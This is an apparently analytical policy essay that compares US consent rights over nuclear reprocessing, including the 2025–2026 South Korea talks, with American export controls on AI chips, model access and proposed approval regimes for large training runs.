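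In *A PEST Analysis Based on the U.S.–Japan Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at South Korea's own atomic energy institute try to explain the difference from Japan by comparing the two countries' politics, economies, societies and technology. They find that Japan had a strong public consensus against nuclear weapons and experience with the whole fuel cycle, while South Korean opinion on nuclear weapons rises and falls with the threat from North Korea. They attribute the result to these circumstances and insist that South Korea is no less reliable.

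Their explanation fits American law, which requires officials to judge the risk in the particular country. It fits India poorly, since India had tested nuclear weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Japan, Euratom and India all had reprocessing plants already when they negotiated advance consent. Washington could not prevent them from learning how to separate plutonium, and each had something to offer in return for a new agreement. South Korea, which gave up its French plant in 1976 and promised in 1992 not to build another, has ended up with fewer rights than those that built plants.

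South Korea has a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but that alone is a poor reason to approve another reprocessing plant. Each new consent gives the next country a precedent to cite, as South Korea cites Japan's. The former American policy of refusing all new countries was at least easy to explain, but it became harder to defend after the United States made an exception for India.

### Support for a process

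President Donald Trump changed the American position, or at least its tone, when he met Lee in October 2025. A joint fact sheet followed in mid-November and appears in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*. In it, the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 2015 agreement and subject to American legal requirements.

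The fact sheet's statement on reprocessing is a political promise to help, and it permits nothing yet. In the next item, the United States "has given approval" for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines, so the negotiators could have written an approval for reprocessing and did not. Some reporters missed this distinction. The New York Sun's *Fuel Reprocessing Agreement Lifts Key Obstacle* reported that Washington had approved the reprocessing needed to fuel a submarine. But South Korea plans to fuel its submarines with low-enriched uranium, which requires a separate agreement because the use is military.

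The promise still matters. American officials had treated reprocessing in South Korea as something to study until 2025, when a president named it as the expected result. If Washington refuses consent, Seoul can accuse it of breaking its word.

### Two routes through Congress

In January 2026 South Korea set up a task force of ministries, regulators and nuclear companies to prepare for the talks. According to The Korea Times' *Korea speeds up preparations for nuclear energy talks with US*, officials left the word "revision" out of the task force's name because they did not want to commit to rewriting the 2015 agreement.

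One route is to use the existing agreement. The commission would identify an acceptable plan, the two governments would put it in writing, and the Energy Secretary would approve it as a subsequent arrangement. Congress would have the usual 15 days to react. This is the quicker route, but South Korea would have to pass all the tests set in 2015, including the one on stocks.

The other route is to revise the agreement and write advance consent into it, as Japan did. The two governments could then loosen the tests, but they would face a longer review. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the President must send Congress a proliferation assessment with a classified annex and determine in writing that the agreement will not be an unreasonable risk to American security. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement. By GAO's reasoning about Japan, the consent would still have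 to pass the timely-warning test.

On either route, opponents could block consent only by passing a joint resolution, as with Japan and India, provided that a revised agreement contains all nine guarantees.

Seoul seems to prefer revising the agreement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, United States continue security talks* reports that Seoul wants "advance consent" in a revised text. Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman linked the civil talks to revising the agreement. Neither government has announced a final choice.

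### The talks since June 2026

The first talks took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026, months later than planned. South Korea had been slow to pass the law for the $350 billion of investment in the United States that Trump had obtained at the same summit. Washington was also complaining about how South Korea treated Coupang, an online retailer listed in New York. The delegations agreed to seek results quickly and review progress during the year, but they announced no decision on reprocessing.

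The two countries had planned a second round of talks for July, but The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026) reports that no date had been set by 1 October. By then, reprocessing had become linked to South Korean investment. In September the Korean news site Newsway reported in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (2026) that the US government wanted to tie a pyroprocessing project to South Korea's investments. On 30 September Trump announced details of $200 billion of these investments, including eight large reactors, and South Korea's foreign ministry hoped that the nuclear talks would now speed up.

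At a briefing in Seoul on 29 October, an American official saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but added that "there are a lot of issues", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Park's (2026) *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* reports that the official also called Korean companies almost mandatory partners in America's nuclear expansion. South Korea therefore has something Washington wants, as India did in 2010, but it has less freedom than India had to withhold it, because it promised the investment in return for lower tariffs.

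The next day a senior official in Lee's office said that the follow-up talks were on hold, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. When the two foreign ministers met in Paris a week later, the talks had still made no substantial progress, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US top diplomats discuss N. Korea, bilateral issues in Paris* (2026). So far the two governments have not set a date to discuss terms again. The new majorities in Congress can hold hearings and press for conditions, but they fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Congress is unlikely to stop Trump and Lee if they agree on terms.

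## American controls on AI chips and models, and proposals for a second approval

South Korea may not reprocess its American-supplied fuel without American consent, but a South Korean company that buys American AI chips does not need American permission to train its own models on them. Training is the computation that produces an AI model. A large training run takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, most of which American companies design. American officials can deny a buyer the chips, and since November 2026 they have also claimed authority over some later uses of them. They do not appear to have a general power to approve or refuse training runs in other countries.

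### What a chip licence covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China, and updated the rules several times over the next two years, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). By late 2026, sellers needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS grants some of these licences. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of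 denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

The requirement covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a country. A Japanese company therefore needs American approval to sell its American chips to a Chinese company, much as a Japanese utility needs it to ship US-obligated fuel to a third country. But American conditions on nuclear fuel also apply to the plutonium a reactor makes from it, whereas training a model on American chips does not by itself place the model under American conditions.

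BIS came closer to regulating training itself in May 2025, when it issued new guidance. According to WilmerHale's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused*, the guidance might trigger licensing requirements for AI-related transactions, though it was not a regulation. BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign data centre would use their chips to train a model for a company from China or another embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered chips the data centre already had. The guidance thus put a condition on later use of the chips, and on training in particular, but only for a few customers and purposes, so a German company training a model for German hospitals did not need to seek a licence under it.

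### The rule that claimed foreign models

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended chip licensing worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and sorted countries into tiers. It also added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's design can run the model without the developer's help.

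Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the control applied to closed weights, which the developer keeps private, if training took at least 10²⁶ computational operations. It also covered certain weights produced abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. No other American rule on AI has come as close to the nuclear conditions on plutonium made abroad.

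Under the diffusion rule, a company outside the United States and its allies would not have needed American approval to carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on such chips. But if it kept the weights private, it could have needed an American licence to send them to another country, even if no American had worked on the model. The rule thus resembled the American right over retransfers of nuclear material more than the right over reprocessing. The control did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could send their weights anywhere except to embargoed countries.

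BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS did not formally remove it, including the control on weights and the provision on foreign-made weights, until November 2026. Because the rule was never enforced, nobody found out whether a foreign developer would have respected the American claim on models trained abroad.

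Meanwhile the administration had turned to promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications abroad as a package. The companies must still comply with export controls, but the order does not require the foreign buyer to seek approval for the models it later trains. In March 2026 reporters learned of a draft rule that would have based licensing on computing power, but the Commerce Department dropped it.

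### Chips already abroad

Chinese companies that could not import American chips could still rent them in other countries' data centres. In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop them getting round the chip controls this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and sellers now also need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in America.

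The more important change restricts how chips are used. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can also apply after export. If the owner of a data centre in Norway lawfully bought chips for local customers and later wants to serve a large Chinese one, it must first get authorisation from BIS. Suppliers must warn customers of this requirement when they sell chips without a licence. Data centres that already had such customers in November got 90 days to obtain authorisation.

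BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the 16-bit precision common in training, the limit is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A run achieving 40 per cent of that peak, a reasonable assumption, would take more than ten years to reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could therefore hardly train a leading model at such a data centre without exceeding the limit. Splitting the run between several sites would probably not help, because BIS adds up the performance of linked data centres that share workloads.

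Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule also covers customers that train models for companies from embargoed countries. If a Singaporean firm rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre needs an American licence. BIS decides such applications case by case. If it refuses, the run cannot lawfully go ahead on those chips, so Washington has something like a power of second approval over foreign training by these customers.

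However, the requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. BIS does not have to examine the model's likely capabilities, and renting the same chips to run a finished model needs the same licence. A Norwegian company could train a far more capable model for itself in the next data hall without approval. The rule is a way to deny rivals computing power, and it gives American officials no say over a dangerous training run by a company from a friendly country.

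This rule also has a different legal basis from the nuclear consent right. India, Japan and Euratom had each signed an agreement with the United States, whereas Norway has made no commitment about its data centres under this rule. The rule binds the owner under American law whether or not the Norwegian government agrees. BIS cannot shut down the data centre directly either. It expects suppliers to check who owns and controls the data centre's customers, and it can cut off future chips if an operator carries on without a licence. The United States relies on much the same threat in nuclear trade.

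### The licence requirement of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond chips and required a licence for foreigners to use two American models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the developer's account. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

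Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

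Lutnick did not say in his letter what had prompted it. Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, attackers could still find elsewhere most of what the restriction removed.

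The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. Lutnick also restricted foreigners from every country under a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

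Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, which is that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a user who sends a model enough questions can train another model on the answers (distillation). The essay doubts that this is enough. A skilled programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In its November rule, BIS avoided much of the difficulty of treating access as an export by attaching the licence to the chips in the data centre, not to the customer's use of them.

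Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions on an approved list, and their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5, and that Anthropic's foreign employees regained access. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

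In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarised. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The Carter administration had bargained in a similar way over Tokai Mura.

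Access to Mythos 5 remained limited after the formal controls ended. Anthropic had restored it only to the American organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners, including foreign ones. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that the model had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

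The episode was a warning to allied governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had included cyber defenders from partner countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that dependence on American models, once a theoretical risk, had become a demonstrated one, and that smaller countries should negotiate guarantees of access. Japan had wanted long-term consent to reprocessing for much the same reason.

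In one respect, the United States has more control over a model that runs on its developer's computers than prior consent has ever given it over reprocessing. India had the Tarapur fuel and a plant to reprocess it, whereas a foreign customer of Anthropic can use the model only through a connection that the company can cut within hours. But Lutnick's letter controlled the use of a finished American model. It could not have stopped a foreign company from training its own, and it would have done little to control a model whose weights were already abroad.

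### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Some proposals would require approval before training starts. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) begins with national regulators. Companies would first have to notify their government of very large runs, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually obtain approval in advance, as they already must for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator could stop a run from starting if it was not satisfied that the risk was low enough. Belfield notes that governments have commonly set the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations, five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He expects the threshold to rise.

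Belfield would add two international institutions. An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor how countries applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulatory system. Belfield models these on the IAEA and the NPT, but his proposal also resembles the American agreements for cooperation, which make supply depend on the recipient accepting conditions.

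Suppose that Brazil joins and its regulator approves a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Only the regulator could have refused that run in advance. If the agency concluded that the regulator was careless, it could presumably withdraw Brazil's certificate, and Brazil would lose access to new chips. The agency would therefore also supervise Brazilian training, but its power would be closer to the American right to suspend Euratom's advance consent than to a right to decide each request.

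Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because so few companies can make them. The goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He would give each advanced chip a registered identity and let auditors check at random that it was where its owner said it was. Data centres might also have to answer cryptographic challenges sent to random chips, since a late response could mean a chip was being used for an undeclared run.

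Belfield's scenarios only work while leading models need huge numbers of scarce chips. He concedes that they would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many small sites. He also considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together. The partners could then settle the terms of each run within the project, so none would need a separate right over the others' data centres.

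### A draft treaty with two thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. Their draft treaty divides training runs by size. The times in the last column assume the 750 H100 chips of the November rule, again at 40 per cent of peak speed:

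| Operations in the run | Treatment under the draft treaty | Time on 750 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Less than about 9 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor the run | About 9 hours to 39 days |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than about 39 days |

The coalition's authorities could refuse a run in the middle band even if a national government had permitted it. A technical body under an Executive Council would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit other states with particular influence over AI.

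The treaty would forbid new training runs as large as those behind leading models, so the approval power would not cover them. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 took about twenty times the computation allowed by the upper threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about four times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers get more out of the same amount each year. The parties could change the thresholds, so a later council might allow larger runs with approval.

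To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the same assumptions as before, a hidden cluster of that size could reach the lower threshold, above which runs would need approval, in about 18 days, but it would need about five years to reach the upper one, above which runs would be prohibited. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Because better algorithms could make even small runs dangerous, the treaty would also restrict some AI research, and compliance with that restriction would be much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

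Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Part of the reason is surely that it would bind the United States too. The nuclear consent right, even in its reciprocal form with Euratom, has burdened the United States very little at home. Under the draft treaty, American companies would need approval for modest training runs from a coalition that China helped lead, and the United States would give up its lead in AI.

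## What a consent right over a training run would have to settle

Suppose that the United States copied its nuclear agreements and asked friendly countries, one by one, for a right of consent over large training runs. A partner has approved a 90-day run on 100,000 American-designed chips in its own territory, and the agreement requires American consent for any run above 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to

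100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about three times the threshold. No such agreement exists. Its drafters would have to decide what the right attaches to, when the partner must ask, whether consent covers one run or a programme, what American silence means, and what Washington can still do once there is a model.

### What the right attaches to

The consent right would be easiest to attach to chips, because they are physical goods and American export rules already cover them. But if it attached only to chips in the partner's territory, the developer could avoid it by renting the same computing power in another country. The agreement would also have to cover rented computing, where American law is unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice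 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and notes that BIS had supported the bill on remote access.

BIS also maintains that renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and an industry had grown up in South-East Asia to supply it. A consent agreement could prevent such a dispute if the partner explicitly promised to treat rented chips like owned ones. It would also have to specify whose approval counts when a French company rents chips in Norway.

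A consent right would have to settle whether it covers a training run when half of the run's 100,000 chips come from outside the United States. For reactors built without American equipment, Euratom's agreement with the United States counts plutonium as American in proportion to the American share of the fuel. This works because one kilogram of plutonium is interchangeable with another in the accounts. A model's weights can't be divided this way, because all the chips contribute to the same set of numbers.

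The drafters could count only the operations done on American chips. With half the chips American, the count would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶, still above the threshold. But once the American share fell below about 32 per cent, the developer could train the same model without American consent. Alternatively, the agreement could cover the whole of any run that used even one American chip. The November rule is close to this. It covers American items mixed with foreign ones and has no exception for small shares, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An all-or-nothing rule is harder to evade, but it gives a partner with good alternatives a reason to buy no American chips.

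However, few advanced chips are entirely free of American claims. BIS asserts authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, even after they are built into a foreign server, as National Law Review explains. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese alternative, might violate American export rules. Since November 2026 chip factories have also needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight point out that companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised designers, so they need specific approval. The partner's other 50,000 chips might therefore be subject to American conditions too.

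The finished weights raise a harder problem. The nuclear wording, "produced through the use of", would cover them and presumably every exact copy. But developers also fine-tune models, by training them further on a smaller set of data, and distil them, by training new models on their answers. If a company in a third country put a few million questions to the partner's model and used Chinese chips to train a small model on the answers, the wording, read literally, would cover the small model and any model later trained on its answers. No one could track this, because the answers are ordinary text that users post online and other developers collect. A workable agreement would probably cover the training run, the original weights, and their copies and fine-tuned versions. It would have to leave distillation mostly to the developer, which can limit how customers use the model and watch for suspicious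 numbers of questions.

### When the partner must ask

Japan had almost finished the Tokai Mura plant when Carter objected to it, and every option his advisers gave him let the plant start operating. A partner that had already installed its chips would be in a similarly strong position. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. Washington would be under less pressure than it was over Tokai Mura, since a data centre can do other work if it isn't allowed to train the model, but refusing would still be easier before the partner had spent the money.

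A developer may not know what it will train on its chips when it orders them. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Just before the run, officials can judge its planned size, how the developer will protect the weights, and how it will test the model. Belfield suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Such a case can show that a developer is careful, but nobody can examine the model before it is trained.

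Waiting for better evidence would delay the request for consent until the run was well under way. If the duty to ask arose only when the count of operations passed 10²⁶, it would arise on day 29. The developer would already have paid for almost a third of the computing and would have a usable model, because developers save copies of the weights throughout training. The duty therefore has to depend on the planned size of the run. Further training of an existing model also has to count towards the same total, or the developer could declare four runs of 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, each starting where the last one stopped.

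An agreement could require consent before a training run starts and tests at fixed points during it, say days 30 and 60. Evaluators could test a saved copy while the run continued, so the chips would not stand idle. If they found something alarming, Washington could suspend its consent.

### One run or a whole programme

The advance consent that the United States gave Japan in 1988 was meant to last thirty years, but the two governments had to change its transport rules within months. A long programme of training runs would be even harder to assess in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. If the partner's runs grew at that rate, one starting three years after the present run would use 64 times as many operations, or about 2 × 10²⁸. Officials who approved the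 present run would know very little about the later model. Consent to a programme would therefore have to limit the size of each run and expire after a year or two.

Deciding on each training run separately looks manageable, at least for the largest models. Belfield expected regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two such runs a year. That would mean at most 20 requests a year worldwide, with only a few from any single partner. But if the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ operations, the number would grow as computing became cheaper and more companies crossed it.

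Raising the threshold would limit the number of runs needing consent but would let through models that regulators once considered worth examining. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that could revise the threshold quickly, guided by capability tests. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation, the panel could adjust the threshold. This is sensible, but a partner that had bought chips under one threshold might face a stricter one before it could use them. The agreement would have to say whether runs already approved kept their old terms.

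A single run is also a poor unit for consent, because developers make a model through many experiments, a large initial run and several rounds of further training. Deciding on each would multiply the paperwork, and officials would learn little from it. Washington could instead consent to one model with a limit on its total computation, for example 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over a year. The developer could then repeat a failed experiment or add a week of training within that limit without asking again.

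### If Washington does not answer

Under American nuclear law, the government's silence does not count as approval, and no deadline binds the final decision. Spent fuel can wait in a pool during a delay. Computing time, however, cannot be stored, and the value of an idle hour is lost, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a report on new futures contracts for chip rental.

If the partner's chips stand idle for 30 days, it loses 72 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $144 million, but rents are now higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for an H100 on 28 November. Prices also vary by measure. In mid-October, the median advertised rate was well above the price in completed rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet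 Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charged even more for on-demand chips from 1 October.

| H100 price in late 2026 | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of a 30-day delay on 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed rentals, mid-October | 2.74 | $197 million |
| Implied rental price, 28 November | 2.95 | $212 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | 3.53 | $254 million |
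| Nebius, on demand from 1 October | 4.50 | $324 million |

The lower figures are probably closer to what a customer for 100,000 chips would pay. Newer chips raise the cost. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November, so 100,000 of them would cost $685 million for 30 days. But a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so about 45,000 could do the same run, which would bring the cost of the delay to roughly $310 million.

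These figures can change quickly. The hourly price of renting an H100 reached $8 in early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. At $8 an hour, the same 30 days would have cost $576 million. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose by 35 per cent and B200 rents by 120 per cent during 2026.

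These estimates all assume that the chips sit idle while Washington decides. Demand is strong enough that the owner could use some of them to run finished models or rent them to other customers, but it would struggle to find work for all 100,000 at short notice for only a month. The developer also loses time against its competitors, which may matter more than the rent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A developer with that lead would lose about a sixth of it in 30 days.

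The agreement would have to settle whether silence from Washington counts as refusal or consent. Treating silence as refusal would let Washington impose a large cost on an ally without making a decision or giving a reason, while treating it as consent would let an overworked office approve a run that nobody had examined. The agreement could set a deadline of 60 days from a complete application and allow one extension with written reasons. After that, silence could count as consent for a run similar to those already approved, and as refusal for one much larger. The ally could also avoid most of the cost of waiting by applying early. Developers plan large runs months ahead, and a 60-day review would not delay a run if they applied 90 days before the chips were ready.

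### What Washington could do once the weights exist

Japan's nuclear agreement lets the United States demand its material back after a serious breach. Returning plutonium would remove it from Japan, but a partner that returned a model's weights could keep a perfect copy, and no inspector could prove that it had deleted every copy.

The copy would also be easy to hide. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on one large drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could transmit it in about 27 minutes. Training took 100,000 chips, but 25 H100s have enough memory to hold the model. With its weights compressed to 8 bits each, the model would fit on 16, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

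Even if Washington suspended its consent on day 60 and the partner stopped the run, the developer would still have the weights from about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. The agreement would have to specify whether the developer may keep those weights, use them or train them further elsewhere.

Washington's best opportunity is therefore to set conditions before the run, especially on security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, but it probably would not stop a major power's intelligence service. Washington could consent on condition that the developer reaches a stated security level before the run starts and keeps the weights in named data centres. The developer would also need separate approval to publish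 the weights, because nobody can reverse publication.

After the training run, Washington could still refuse the developer new chips and ask American cloud companies not to run the model. These steps would limit how many customers the developer could serve, but they would not stop a thief, or a ministry in the partner's own government, from using a single copy.

### Counting chips and counting plutonium

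The IAEA can weigh and measure plutonium, and a country that wants to divert it has to move it. An inspector who finds 100,000 chips where the partner declared them learns very little about their use, because the operator can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a new model within hours, without moving them.

Ansari reviews ways to tell the difference from outside. In tests, software that monitored power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and researchers have not systematically tested such software against someone who disguises the work. Even 95 per cent may be too low. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of them undeclared training runs, and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also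 flag 49 innocent jobs, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

Power meters alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm. Existing laws with computation thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. Washington would have even less evidence than it had with Euratom, whose own inspectors at least measured the plutonium before reporting a total.

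The number of operations in a training run is also a less stable measure of danger than a quantity of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about enough for a bomb in any country and any decade, but a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. An authority that counted the operations perfectly could therefore still misjudge the danger.

### Models that stay below the threshold

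A developer that wanted to avoid the agreement could start from an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is 4 per cent of the threshold, and the partner's 100,000 chips could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. Distillation also takes far less computation than the original training, because the new model learns from the answers of an already capable model.

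The drafters could count the operations used to train the original model, as well as those used to fine-tune it, toward the consent threshold. A company that adds a few weeks of training to a very large open model would then need consent, but so would a small firm that adapts the same model to answer questions about tax forms, and there may be thousands of such firms. Exempting small additions would let some dangerous training go ahead without consent, because a little further training can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill.

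Developers can also improve results without more training. A model that works longer on each question, or produces many answers and chooses the best, can match a larger model that answers at once. After a permitted run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the partner could use all 100,000 chips to run the model this way, and none of that computation would count toward a training threshold.

The November rule largely avoids this difficulty because it limits how much computing power certain customers can use for almost any purpose. The partner's cluster is about 133 times the rule's limit of 750 H100s. But such a limit suits customers whom Washington wants to hold back altogether. An ally under the same limit would need consent for ordinary commercial work, and would have far stronger reasons to object to that than to a review of a few large runs.

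### Chips and models from elsewhere

The partner would accept an American veto mainly because it needed American chips, and evidence from late 2026 suggests it would still need them. Rents for the older H100 were rising when one would expect them to fall. In China, where the government has spent years promoting domestic chips, companies were still paying more for Nvidia's. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes a company in southern China looking to rent up to ten H200 units for no more than 134,000 yuan each a month. That was about the going rate, and rents for Nvidia chips were rising across the market. One customer is weak evidence, but it would be odd to pay such prices if domestic chips were a full substitute.

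Nine days after the November rule took effect, EconoTimes reported that the limits could delay the next model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, from November into 2027. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, might have to wait 12 months or longer between releases instead of six. Both companies are known for open-weight models. If the forecast is right, some of the main alternatives to American models depend on rented American chips. But the models these companies have already published would remain available even if their next ones were delayed by a year.

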